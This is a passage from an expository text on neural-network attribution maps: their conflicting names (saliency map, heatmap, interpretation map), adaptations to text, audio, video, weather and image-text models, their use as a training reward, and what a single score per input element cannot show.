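Readers cannot recover these choices from the finished picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling every drawing with the class name, its prediction score and the sign of the attributions shown. A caption should also name the computation, including any baseline, because a score of 0 means different things in different methods. It should give the clipping limit, which determines how many pixels get the full colour, and a scale showing which score each colour represents. If the program rescaled the map, the scale needs to show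 the original scores, not just "low" and "high".

For a photograph of a greyhound, a sufficient caption could read, "Greyhound, probability 0.93. The map shows integrated gradients of the raw class score from a black baseline, summed over colour channels. Green is positive and red is negative. Magnitudes are clipped at the 99th percentile, and full colour means a magnitude of 0.004 or more." The 0.004 figure lets a reader tell this map from one whose scores are ten times smaller.

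## What the names saliency map, heatmap and interpretation map refer to

Readers can't tell from the words "saliency map" or "heatmap" in a caption how the scores were computed. Attribution maps have about ten names in the literature. Some refer to a computation, while others refer only to how people draw the scores or what they hope to learn from them. Several also have a second meaning unrelated to explaining a network. The clearest case is "saliency map", which comes from vision research.

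### What draws the eye and what changes a class score

In neuroscience, a saliency map records how much each place in a scene stands out. Koch and Ullman (1984) proposed such a map in *Selecting one Among the Many* to explain how the visual system chooses the next place to examine. They started from a two-stage theory of vision, in which the brain first processes simple features such as colour, movement and edge orientation across the whole scene at once. In the second stage, it examines one place at a time, which allows it to recognise objects.

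Each simple feature has its own map, where a place scores high if it differs from its surroundings. A red blob is conspicuous among green blobs but not among other red ones. The saliency map combines these feature maps into a single measure of conspicuity. A network of simple units then finds the highest value, and the visual system examines that place next. Koch and Ullman proposed this in *Shifts in selective visual attention*, a 1985 journal article. Itti and Koch (2001) credit the proposal with the first explicit model of how networks of neurons could control visual attention.

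*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) implements the idea as a program for colour photographs. The program computes 42 feature maps (6 for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for edge orientation) and combines them into one saliency map. For a photograph of 640 × 480 pixels, this map has 40 × 30 positions. In one photograph, the program first selected an orange telephone box because of its strong colour contrast, then temporarily suppressed that location and moved to the next most salient one. The program has no classes and was not trained to recognise anything, so its map depends only on the photograph and a fixed set of rules.

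The term "saliency map" was well established before anyone applied it to image classifiers. Niebur and Koch presented a saliency-map model at a machine-learning conference in 1995, in *Control of Selective Visual Attention*. By 2000, most models of visual search used a saliency map, according to *A saliency-based search mechanism for overt and covert shifts of visual attention* (2000).

Simonyan and colleagues gave the term "saliency map" a new meaning in 2013. Their "class saliency map" is the magnitude of the gradient of a class score. They do not explain why they chose the word "saliency", and none of the 13 works they cite is about visual attention.

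The two kinds of map can highlight entirely different parts of an image. In a photograph of a brown dog on dry grass next to a bright red ball, a model of visual attention would probably give the ball the highest value. A class saliency map for "greyhound" might instead highlight the dog's muzzle and give the ball a score near zero. The class saliency map would also change if someone chose another class or network.

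Both meanings are still in use, and both now involve deep networks. Researchers train networks to predict where people will look in a photograph, and they also call this prediction a saliency map. That map is a network's output, whereas a class saliency map explains a network's output. One could compute an attribution map for a gaze-predicting network to find which pixels led it to predict that people would look at a ball, for example.

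### Names for drawings, quantities and methods

The name "heatmap" refers to how the map is drawn, since any array of numbers shown as colours is a heatmap, including a weather map of temperatures. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, use "heatmap" as their general term for attribution maps because one of the methods they tested is called Saliency. Their title, however, uses "saliency methods" for the whole family.

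Tjoa and Guan also use "heatmap" for arrays that are not attribution maps. They wrote a program that draws artificial cells of nine types, plus a tenth class of images without a cell. For each image, the program also produces a "ground-truth heatmap", with 0.9 for the parts that distinguish the class, 0.4 for the rest of the cell and 0 for the background. They compared the maps from nine explanation methods with these ground-truth heatmaps. The program doesn't use a classifier to make them, so they show where a person would expect high scores, and a network could classify the cells correctly using other features of the images.

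"Sensitivity map" literally describes the gradient, but Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a requirement that the gradient fails. If an input and its baseline differ in one element and have different class scores, that element must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient for that element can be zero if the class score has levelled off at the input.

"Relevance map" comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, but other authors use "relevance" more loosely. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, for example, calls a pixel's value in the map its relevance whichever method produced it. "Importance map" does not refer to any particular computation.

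"Explanation map" can refer to a picture or to the function that produces the scores. Adebayo and colleagues use it in the second sense, with "map" having its mathematical meaning of a rule that assigns an output to every input.

The name "class activation map" originally referred to a single method, but Boopathy and colleagues also apply it to Grad-CAM and a later variant. The shorter name "activation map" usually means one of the grids of activations inside the network, which does not by itself explain any class score. Akhtar (2023) uses the shorter name this way in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* when he explains why coarse maps need enlarging.

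### Conflicting classifications

Authors who try to organise these terms arrange them in opposite ways. Kindermans and colleagues treat saliency as the general category and attribution as one part of it. They divide saliency methods into three kinds:

- gradients, which measure sensitivity;
- signal methods, which look for the input patterns that activate units in later layers;
- attribution methods, which divide the output among the input elements so that the scores approximately add up to it.

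By this definition, a plain gradient map is a saliency map but not an attribution map. Other authors use "attribution map" as the general term and avoid "saliency map", because papers use "saliency map" both for the gradient map and for maps in general. *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" among other alternative names. Despite its title, the chapter mostly uses "pixel attribution", which it defines as feature attribution for images.

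Akhtar finds that authors usually write "saliency map" when a method relies on activations inside the network and "attribution map" when it calculates gradients back to the input. He adds that the two terms are technically synonyms and that many papers use them interchangeably. The table shows how three sources classify the same methods.

| Method | Kindermans and colleagues | Boopathy and colleagues | Akhtar |
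|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Saliency, but not attribution | Pixel sensitivity map | Attribution map |
| Integrated gradients | Attribution | Pixel sensitivity map | Attribution map, by his definition |
| Relevance propagation | Attribution | Not classified | Saliency map |
| Grad-CAM | Not classified | Class activation map | Saliency map |

A plain gradient is therefore an attribution map for Akhtar but not for Kindermans and colleagues. Kindermans and colleagues usefully distinguish rates of change from shares of an output, but they do not apply the distinction strictly. They include gradient × input among the attribution methods, although its scores generally do not add up to the output.

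### Interpretation as a map and as an act

Boopathy and colleagues use "interpretation map" for both class activation maps and pixel sensitivity maps. They define it generally as a function I(x, c) that reflects where the input x contributes to the decision on class c. The same paper also uses the terms "feature importance map", "localization map", "gradient saliency map" and, for integrated gradients, "axiomatic attribution map".

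Such a broad term can hide a condition that matters. Boopathy and colleagues study adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network choose the wrong class. They wanted to know whether an attacker could change the prediction without visibly changing the interpretation maps. Suppose a network gives a photograph x a score of 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish", but "fish" scores highest for the altered photograph x′. For each of the two classes, we can add up how much the map changes over all pixels, ignoring the direction of each change. Boopathy and colleagues prove that the average of these two totals must be at least half the original gap between the class scores:

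½ (Σᵢ |Iᵢ(x, monkey) − Iᵢ(x′, monkey)| + Σᵢ |Iᵢ(x, fish) − Iᵢ(x′, fish)|) ≥ ½ (f_monkey(x) − f_fish(x))

Here the average change must be at least 3. The proof relies on completeness, which means that a map's scores add up to the class score, apart from a fixed baseline. Such a map must change by at least as much as its class score. For "fish" to overtake "monkey", the two class scores must together change by at least 6, so the two maps must as well.

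The result holds for integrated gradients and class activation mapping, which satisfy completeness, but not for every interpretation map. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient for a class is the same for all images, so an attack could change the prediction without changing the gradient maps. The term "interpretation map" covers maps with and without completeness, so anyone who applies the result has to check for it.

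In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) use "interpretation" to mean assigning meaning to the output of an explanation. They define an explanation as the process of describing facts about a model in a way that helps people understand them, and they call its output the explanans. An attribution map is an explanans, so interpretation happens after the map is finished. If a viewer sees high scores on a chicken's beak, their interpretation might be that the network detected the beak and associates it with "chicken". Palacio and colleagues add that people must first agree on how to read the map, including which colours stand for high values.

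The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) follows these definitions on its website about evaluating explanations. Its *Terminology & Notation* describes interpretation as the user's internal process of deriving meaning. In this sense, "the interpretation changed" would mean that a viewer had reached a different conclusion, possibly from the same map, whereas for Boopathy and colleagues it would mean that the scores had changed.

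These names have at least two more meanings. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, define interpretation as a mapping from input to meaning, which a person or a machine can carry out. A person interprets a tweet by judging it sarcastic, and a classifier interprets a photograph by assigning it a class. Under this definition, the prediction is the interpretation, and an attribution map helps explain it. Blandfort and colleagues call methods that explain individual decisions "heatmapping".

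They propose this definition as an alternative to the one in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, which defines interpretation as translating an abstract concept, such as a class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". A synthesized image of a typical dog would fit that older definition better than an attribution map for one photograph, because the synthesized image represents the class "dog" as a whole.

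### Mistakes that follow from the names

The most common risk is mistaking a gradient for a contribution. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, describe importance maps and salience maps as measures of how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They then present the gradient as a simple way to generate such maps and use its absolute value as each feature's importance. *Saliency Maps* similarly treats gradients as contributions when it recommends showing "negative and positive contributions" separately in a gradient map.

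In the 2 × 2 example, someone who read the map of absolute gradients this way would conclude that pixels 2 and 4 contributed equally to the class score, although pixel 4 contributes nothing when measured from a black baseline.

Another mistake is to compare an attribution map with eye-tracking data as if both measured attention. An image classifier's attribution map measures how the class score depends on the pixels, while an eye tracker records where a person's eyes point. The classifier usually processes the whole photograph in one pass, with no gaze that moves from place to place. The field's wording encourages the mistake. Tjoa and Guan write that heatmaps point at where a model is "looking", and Boopathy and colleagues use a similar phrase.

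Eye movements are an imperfect measure of human attention. Itti and colleagues note that the path of the eyes can differ from the path of attention when a person controls it deliberately. Earlier research had found that people tend to look at places with more fine detail than average. Itti and colleagues' program, which they designed to imitate human attention, also selected such places. The first had about 2.5 times the average amount of detail, and the eighth had about 1.6 times. They concluded that the program selected informative places, as people do, but that its choices were not necessarily similar to human eye movements.

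It can still be useful to ask whether a classifier depends on the parts of a photograph that people look at. However, attribution maps and eye-tracking data may correlate highly only because most of the photographs show the object in the middle, where both have their highest values. A researcher could check this by comparing the eye-tracking data with a plain blob in the centre of every picture. If the blob matches the data nearly as well as the attribution maps do, the maps' match is weak evidence that the classifier depends on the parts people look at. A poor match is not necessarily a fault, because a network can classify a photograph correctly from parts that people ignore.

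"Attention map" causes a further confusion, because attention is also a step in the computation of a transformer. In this step, the model uses attention weights to compute, for each token, a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights for one token look much like a coarse attribution map when drawn over an image, but a high weight does not guarantee a large contribution. For example, if a token's weights are 0.9 for one patch and 0.1 for another, and the patches have the values 0 and 5, the result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which comes entirely from the patch with the low weight.

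Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class. In an image classifier, they are also the same for every class score. Some methods combine the weights from several layers or adapt them to a class, which makes their maps closer to attribution maps. A reader therefore needs to know whether an "attention map" shows the weights themselves or the result of such a method.

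The names also make it easy to miss relevant papers. A search for "attribution map" would not find Simonyan and colleagues' paper, which never uses the word "attribution". An exact search for "saliency map" may miss Noack and colleagues' paper, which uses "salience map", and would return unrelated papers on eye movements and on the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, a technique that changes pixels with large gradients to fool a network. A more reliable search combines several names for the map with the names of methods, such as "integrated gradients" and "Grad-CAM", which are more specific.

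"Attribution" can also refer to training data or to parts of the model instead of the input. For example, Akhtar mentions a study that used Shapley values to measure how important individual neurons were for an output.

| Name | Origin | Literal meaning | What authors use it for | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Research on vision; since 2013 also class gradients | How much each place stands out | Predictions of what draws the eye, gradient maps, or any attribution map | Whether the map explains a class score |
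| Heatmap | Graphics | Numbers drawn as colours | Attribution maps, drawings of them, or target maps made without a network | What the numbers measure |
| Sensitivity map | The gradient | How fast the class score changes | Gradient maps, but also integrated gradients | Whether the scores are rates of change or contributions |
| Relevance map | Relevance propagation | How much of the class score each element receives | Maps from relevance propagation, or any attribution map | The method and its propagation rules |
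| Importance map | Everyday language | How much each element matters | Any attribution map, including gradient maps | How the authors measure importance |
| Explanation map | Everyday language and mathematics | An explanation in the form of a map, or a function that returns one | Any attribution map, or the method that computes it | Whether "map" means an array or a function |
| Interpretation map | Research on interpretability | An interpretation in the form of a map | Class activation maps and pixel-level maps | Whether the scores satisfy completeness |
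| Class activation map | A method for convolutional networks | Activations weighted for one class | That method, Grad-CAM and its variants | The layer and the size of its grid |
| Attention map | Research on vision; transformers | Where attention goes | Eye-tracking data, attention weights, or class-specific maps made from them | Whether the map changes with the class |
| Attribution map | Methods that assign parts of an output to the input | Scores assigned to input elements | Only maps that satisfy completeness, or any map of this kind | Which of these two definitions applies |

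### Attempts to agree on terms

Recent authors often add a qualifier to "attribution". Bacha and George's *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) needs both "training" and "feature" because its method connects a prediction to regions of training images. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "additive" for scores that add up, a property that Kindermans and colleagues had included in the meaning of "attribution". Clark and colleagues' study of watermarks, *Feature salience* (2026), is about attribution maps but still uses "salience" in the older sense of how much something stands out in an image.

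Palacio and colleagues argue that the field needs shared definitions before it can compare methods or show that they meet legal requirements. They list definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from twelve earlier works, only two of which define both terms. As a warning, they point to research on adversarial examples, where many proposed defences quickly proved ineffective. They blame this partly on the lack of a clear definition of an attack. The comparison supports defining the problem precisely, but it is weaker evidence that everyone needs to use the same names.

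The proposal by Palacio and colleagues has not settled the terminology. They use "explanation" for the process and call the output the explanans, whereas Akhtar, who also set out to clear up the terminology, prefers "explanation" for the output of a method. Each usage is consistent, but anyone reading both works has to remember which meaning applies.

DFKI's notation avoids part of the problem by specifying what a map explains as a triple (θ, x, y), where θ is the model, x the input and y the class. But a gradient map and an integrated gradients map can share the same triple, so the notation does not identify the method used to compute the scores.

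## Maps for text, sound, video, volumes and combined inputs

An attribution map requires only a model, an input and a class, whether the input is a photograph, a sentence or a weather forecast. Each kind of input has different elements, so the map has a different shape. People can also read some of these inputs much more easily than others.

### Text

An attribution map for text gives each token one score, so a sentence of 12 tokens has 12 scores. The gradient contains many more numbers, because a language model represents each token as a vector called an embedding, often with thousands of components, and the gradient has one entry for each component. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out that these components mean nothing to people, so a program has to combine each token's entries into one score.

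Suppose a classifier computes a class score for "positive review" from the sentence "not a good film". The vectors and gradients below are invented and have only two components. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient entries. The last column multiplies each gradient entry by the matching vector component and adds up the products.

| Token | Vector | Gradient | Sum of gradient | Norm of gradient | Gradient × input, summed |
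|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (−0.5, 0.5) | (3, −3) | 0 | 4.24 | −3 |
| a | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| good | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| film | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.3 |

The sum gives "not" the same score as "a" because the two large entries for "not" cancel, while the norm ranks "not" highest. The norm is the better measure of sensitivity here. Adding the derivatives of a pixel's three colour channels at least measures the effect of brightening the pixel, but raising all the components of a word vector together has no such meaning. The sum also depends on the choice of axes, even though rotating the axes of the vector space and adjusting the network's next layer to match leaves every class score unchanged. With suitable axes, the gradient for "not" becomes (4.24, 0), so its sum rises from 0 to 4.24 while its norm stays the same.

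The norm is never negative, however, so it can't show that "not" counts against the class. Gradient × input can be negative, and rotating the axes doesn't affect it either.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists earlier papers that used the norm, the mean, the mean absolute value or the product with the embedding. It counts six variants of the plain gradient alone, because each of three ways to combine the entries can start from either the raw class score or the probability. The norm formula in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* leaves out the square root, which keeps the ranking but changes the proportions, so "not" would look 3.6 times as strong as "good" instead of 1.9 times.

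Tokens are often only pieces of words, so their scores usually need to be merged into one score per word. *Inseq* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for attributing generated text, calls this merging "a fundamental but often overlooked step". Its example is the word "Explanation", which a model may split into "Expl" and "anation". If the scores are contributions, adding the two gives the word's contribution. If they are norms, the sum tends to grow with the number of pieces, so a rare word can look important only because the model splits it into many tokens.

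Adding up token scores over whole sentences favours long sentences. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sums token scores over words, sentences or paragraphs and colours the background of the text to match. A sentence of 40 tokens that each score 0.1 gets a total of 4, twice the score of a single decisive token with 2. Long passages also cover more of the screen with colour. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments will look more important than their scores imply, though they found this wasn't a major problem in the cases they tried.

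One of those cases shows why sentences can be a useful unit. A developer's prompt for recommending dishes contained several worked examples, and the model told a user who can't eat eggs that a quiche was "worth trying". In the map for that recommendation, one line of an earlier example was especially dark. The line was about a soup containing onions, which the imaginary customer disliked. The developer read on and found the mistake in the next line, which recommended the soup anyway.

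### Text that a model writes

A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every output token, and each prediction has its own map. With 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the maps contain 200,000 scores. Each output token also depends on the output tokens before it, which adds another 19,900 scores. *TokenShapley* (2025) looks for the context tokens that contributed most to each token of the response.

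Two hundred maps of the same prompt are too many to read, so people usually reduce them to one. They can explain a single word or sentence of the response, or the response as a whole. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the whole response by adding up the log-probabilities of all the output tokens. The total is the log-probability of the whole response, which gives the attribution method a single number to explain. For methods such as gradient × input, the map of the total equals the sum of the 200 separate maps, and one backward pass computes it. But a prompt word that made one sentence of the response more likely and another less likely can end up with a score near zero.

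Prompts are also harder to credit correctly when a model reasons at length before answering. If the reasoning already mentions Shakespeare, the answer "Shakespeare" is easy to predict from the reasoning, so the map gives the prompt little credit. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) reports that existing methods tend to credit the intermediate reasoning and become extremely slow on long responses. Its method, FlashTrace, first traces the answer to the reasoning tokens and then traces those back to the prompt. Even one step of tracing back from the reasoning made the maps more faithful.

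*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the context tokens replaced by the end-of-text marker. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the replaced tokens. In the backward pass, it replaces each derivative with a secant slope, which is the change in a unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. For the ReLU in the 2 × 2 example, the input rises from −1 for a black image to 1.1 for the actual image, and the output rises from 0 to 1.1. The secant slope is therefore 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, although the derivative at the actual image is 1. Where two changing quantities are multiplied, as in attention, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. The token scores then add up to the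 measured difference, so summing the scores in a sentence or passage gives its share of that difference.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning tasks, with 1,243 examples in all. When they removed the highest-scoring tokens first, the probability of the response fell fastest with DeltaTrace on 10 of the 13 sets. FlashTrace did better on the other three, in which the model had to look up several keys at once. The test slightly favours DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference.

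Another test, which doesn't depend on the marker, measured how much of the relevant text was among the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution. When the model had to find two values, DeltaTrace recovered 78% of the relevant text and FlashTrace recovered 53%. When it had to look up eight keys, DeltaTrace recovered only 14% and FlashTrace only 8%.

### Long inputs

Long prompts also make attribution slow. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples for its full method on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting each input into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.54. Faithfulness may fall further when the answer combines facts from distant parts of the text, because no single window contains them all.

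Another solution is to use larger elements. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines attribution for any set of sources the user chooses in the input. *TracLLM* (2025) treats whole texts in the context as the elements, so a prompt with 50 documents needs 50 scores. Its method still has to run the model on many altered versions of the context, and *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that this takes hundreds of seconds for one response. DeltaTrace runs the model forwards twice and backwards once, so it needed a total of 11.4 seconds for 16 examples, about the same as FlashTrace with one tracing step. The papers used different models, inputs and hardware, so these times are only roughly comparable.

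### Sound and time series

A sound recording is a waveform, a long list of air-pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second, a five-second clip has 80,000 of them, and its attribution map gives each one a score. A viewer can see when the high scores occur but can't tell from the waveform whether they belong to a bark or a siren. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) calls such maps hard to interpret.

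A spectrogram is easier to read than a waveform. It shows time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, and its brightness shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A siren appears as a line that rises and falls. If a network takes spectrograms as input, its attribution maps already have this layout, but scores for a waveform have to be converted to it.

Suppose a signal has four measurements, x = (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). It is the sum of a constant part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a rapidly alternating part, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). A network that detects the alternation computes f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ = 2. Gradient × input gives the time map (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5), in which every measurement has a nonzero score and no single moment stands out.

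Each measurement's score can now be divided in proportion to what each part contributed to that measurement:

Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ / xₙ) × Rₙ

Here Rₙ is the score of measurement n, xₙ is its value and cₖₙ is the amount part k contributes to xₙ. The constant part gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the alternating part gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Both maps add up to 2, but only the second clearly shows that the network responds to the alternation.

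*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) attributes predictions to the frequencies in a whole recording by placing an extra layer in front of the network. The layer rebuilds the waveform from its frequencies, so the network receives the same input and gives the same output as before, but relevance propagation can continue one layer further back, to the frequencies. The paper tested the method on artificial signals whose relevant frequencies were known. On the simplest task, nearly all the relevance fell on those frequencies.

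Each column of a spectrogram summarises a brief window of the recording. A shorter window shows more precisely when a sound occurred but less precisely what its pitch was, and a longer window does the reverse. A blurred patch in the attribution map may therefore come from the window rather than the network.

The same transfer works for integrated gradients. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) shows that computing them directly on the frequencies gives the same result as computing them on the waveform and adding the extra layer afterwards. This holds because the transform is linear, so a straight path between two waveforms is also a straight path between their frequencies.

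*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses wavelets instead, which are short waves that each have a position and a scale. It computes the gradient for each wavelet coefficient with the chain rule, multiplying the gradient for the input by the derivatives of the step that rebuilds the input from the coefficients. This works for sounds, images and volumes. One level of a standard wavelet transform turns a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels into four grids of 112 × 112 coefficients, one for the coarse picture and three for fine detail in different directions. The map has the same number of scores as a pixel map, 50,176, but not the image's shape. It can show that a network relies on fine texture rather than broad outlines, which a pixel map cannot separate because both lie in the same place.

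### Video and medical volumes

A video adds time to height and width. Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026), in *Expresso-AI*, trained networks to estimate the severity of a person's depression from videos of their face, and explained the estimates with DeepLIFT. A clip of 16 frames, each with 112 × 112 pixels and three colour channels, has 602,112 scores. Summing over the channels leaves 200,704 scores, which can be played as a video of heatmaps. Summing over each whole frame leaves 16, which show when in the clip the evidence for a higher or lower estimate occurred.

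A program that draws heatmaps for a video can rescale each frame separately or use one scale for the whole clip. Rescaling each frame separately hides differences in strength between frames, just as it does between separate maps. It can also make a region flicker when its score stays the same but the frame's maximum changes. Using one scale for the whole clip avoids both problems.

Moreno and colleagues use one scale for the whole space-time volume and leave 2% of the attributions outside its range. Their rule uses a cumulative sum, so the 2% is presumably a share of the total attribution rather than of the pixels. Like clipping in a still image, this keeps a few extreme pixels from making everything else look black, including the other 15 frames. But if a blink in one frame produced those extreme scores, the visualization would understate the blink.

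The resulting maps were reportedly very smooth, unlike the scattered dots usual in still images. Dividing all the scores by the same number can't smooth them. The maps more likely looked smooth because a common scale keeps noise dark in frames where little happened, whereas rescaling each frame separately amplifies it.

A medical scan raises the same choice, with slices instead of frames. If the program rescaled each slice of a 200-slice CT scan separately, a doctor scrolling through them would find a bright spot in every one, even if only three contributed much to the prediction. A common scale makes those three easier to find. Separate scaling can still help the doctor examine a faint pattern within a slice, if the display shows that slice's actual maximum attribution.

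### Weather grids

Weather models take in temperature, humidity and other variables on a grid that covers the globe, at several heights in the atmosphere. An attribution map therefore has one grid for each variable and height, and another set for every forecast time. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for displaying these grids. The tool works with the weather model Aurora, which returns a forecast rather than a class, so the user has to choose one number to explain, such as the average humidity in a box around Zurich about 1,500 metres above sea level.

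The tool draws signed scores with a diverging colour scale centred on zero, and non-negative scores with a scale that runs in one direction. Users can replace the filled colours with contour lines, which is useful because meteorologists need to see other layers along with the attribution map. For example, temperature or humidity can fill the background while red lines show positive scores and blue lines show negative ones.

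For a warm, humid day in July 2024, integrated gradients gave positive scores to the temperature southeast of Zurich and negative scores to a region near Lyon. RISE, which hides random parts of the input, highlighted similar regions, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of the baseline. For later forecast times, the high scores moved to western France and northern Spain. A wind layer showed a steady flow from there towards Zurich.

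This explanation is plausible, since humid air must have a source. Koprolin and colleagues caution that such visual agreement isn't enough evidence for a physical mechanism, and they have not yet evaluated the tool with weather scientists.

### Images and words together

Models that answer questions about pictures process image patches and words as one sequence of tokens, so an attribution map can rank both on one scale. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods ranked image patches too low. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, but two earlier methods included no image patches among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Many of those tokens were punctuation marks or the letters of the answer options.

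VTRACE measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the image, the text or both are masked. It then divides the total drop between image and text by averaging over the two possible orders of removal. If the drops are 4, 6 and 8 respectively, the image accounts for ½ × (4 + 8 − 6) = 3 and the text for ½ × (6 + 8 − 4) = 5. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that they make up three eighths of the total, without changing the ranking of the patches.

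VTRACE also adds up all the paths by which a patch influences the answer through words in the reasoning. In one picture, a police officer's cap was important for the answer but ranked only 164th of 176 patches by direct influence. Adding the paths through words such as "wearing" and "badge" raised it to second. On six sets of visual questions, Yuan and colleagues report that the response's probability fell faster when they removed tokens in VTRACE's order, with an 18% better score on that test.

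A single ranking still doesn't show which word goes with which part of the picture. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) show this by scoring every pair of a word token and an image patch. They study CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. For a caption of six tokens and an image of 14 × 14 patches, the map is a table of 1,176 scores, with a row for each token and a column for each of the 196 patches.

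The scores of all the word-patch pairs add up to the similarity between caption and image. To view the scores as a picture, someone has to pick one word's row of 196 patch scores or add up the rows for several words. Adding rows can hide a mismatch, for example if a patch fits "cake" with a score of 4 and clashes with "boy" with a score of −3, which leaves a total of 1.

Shankar and colleagues added up the rows for the first few words of a sentence to imitate a listener who has heard only that much. In a classic experiment, people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at the cake in a picture before anyone mentioned it. With "the boy will move", several objects were possible. On the 18 drawings from that experiment, the maps of all four CLIP models favoured the expected object more strongly after verbs like "eat", but only once the researchers had discarded the negative scores. People's preference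 also becomes less dependent on the verb once they hear the noun, but this change was statistically significant in only one of the four models.

Models that generate answers can produce even more attribution maps. Dong and Crisan obtained a different map of a chart for every text token and every layer, and concluded that no single map always captures how the model reached its answer.

### Maps as a training reward

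In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use attribution maps to train a model as well as explain it. For each word of an answer, their method estimates how much each image patch contributed through the words in the model's reasoning. It drops the negative values and adds up the maps for all the words. The model receives a reward equal to the share of the combined map that falls inside a box that people drew around the part of the image that mattered for the question. It also receives rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

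The table shows how the maps changed on test questions.

| Model | Share of the map inside the box | Maps with their highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

These gains alone are weak evidence that the model now relies on the right regions, because training rewarded the same quantity. A model could learn to move its attention into the box without changing what its answers depend on. This is easier because the maps count only direct contributions through attention. Gong and colleagues concede that other maps may be more faithful, and chose theirs because it needs no extra run of the model. Their map did well when they removed high-scoring pixels, but they ran that test on an original model, before training targeted the map.

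The answers are better evidence of the reward's effect than the maps are. The larger of the two models improved on nine of ten sets of visual questions, though part of the gain came from earlier ordinary training on worked solutions. Adding the map reward raised the average over nine sets by 1.5 percentage points compared with the same training without it. So the reward seems to have had a real effect on the model, but a much smaller one than the change in the maps suggests.

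### When people cannot read the input

The map's shape ties each score to a known input element, which is useful for computation even when people can't read the raw input. A program needs this link to add up the scores in a video frame or to transfer them from a waveform to a spectrogram.

To interpret an attribution map, viewers need something readable in the same coordinates, which doesn't have to be the input itself. For a weather grid it can be a coastline and a layer of wind, and for a sound it can be the spectrogram. A recording can also be played with everything except its high-scoring parts muted. Readability also depends on the viewer, since a cardiologist can read a heart trace that most people see as just a jagged line.

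No such layer exists for unlabelled numbers from another program. Shuffling the numbers while keeping each score with its number would lose nothing a person could use. The scores become informative only if someone finds out what the numbers stand for.

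## What one score per element leaves out, and tests of whether a map reflects its model

Even when people can read the input, an attribution map gives them only one number for each element. Some facts about a network can't be expressed this way, however carefully the scores are computed and drawn.

### Three networks with the same map

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a dog's ear is visible in a picture and 0 if it is hidden, and x₂ is the same for the muzzle. Three networks could compute the class score for "dog" in these ways:

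- x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both parts are visible;
- (x₁ + x₂)/2, which rises by a half for each visible part;
- x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 1 if at least one part is visible.

With both parts visible, all three class scores are 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) they are all 0. On the straight path between these points, both inputs equal α. The derivative with respect to the ear is therefore α in the first network, ½ in the second and 1 − α in the third. Each averages ½ over the path, as do the derivatives with respect to the muzzle, so integrated gradients give the map (½, ½) for all three networks.

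The map satisfies completeness in every case, but it doesn't show how covering the ear would change the class score. The score would fall to 0 in the first network and to ½ in the second, and stay at 1 in the third.

Occlusion measures this by removing one part at a time, which gives (1, 1) for the first network, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 0) for the third. But these maps are ambiguous too. The function x₁ + x₂ also gets (1, 1), although each part contributes to the output independently of the other. A function that always returns 1 gets (0, 0), the same map as the third network, but its output doesn't depend on either part.

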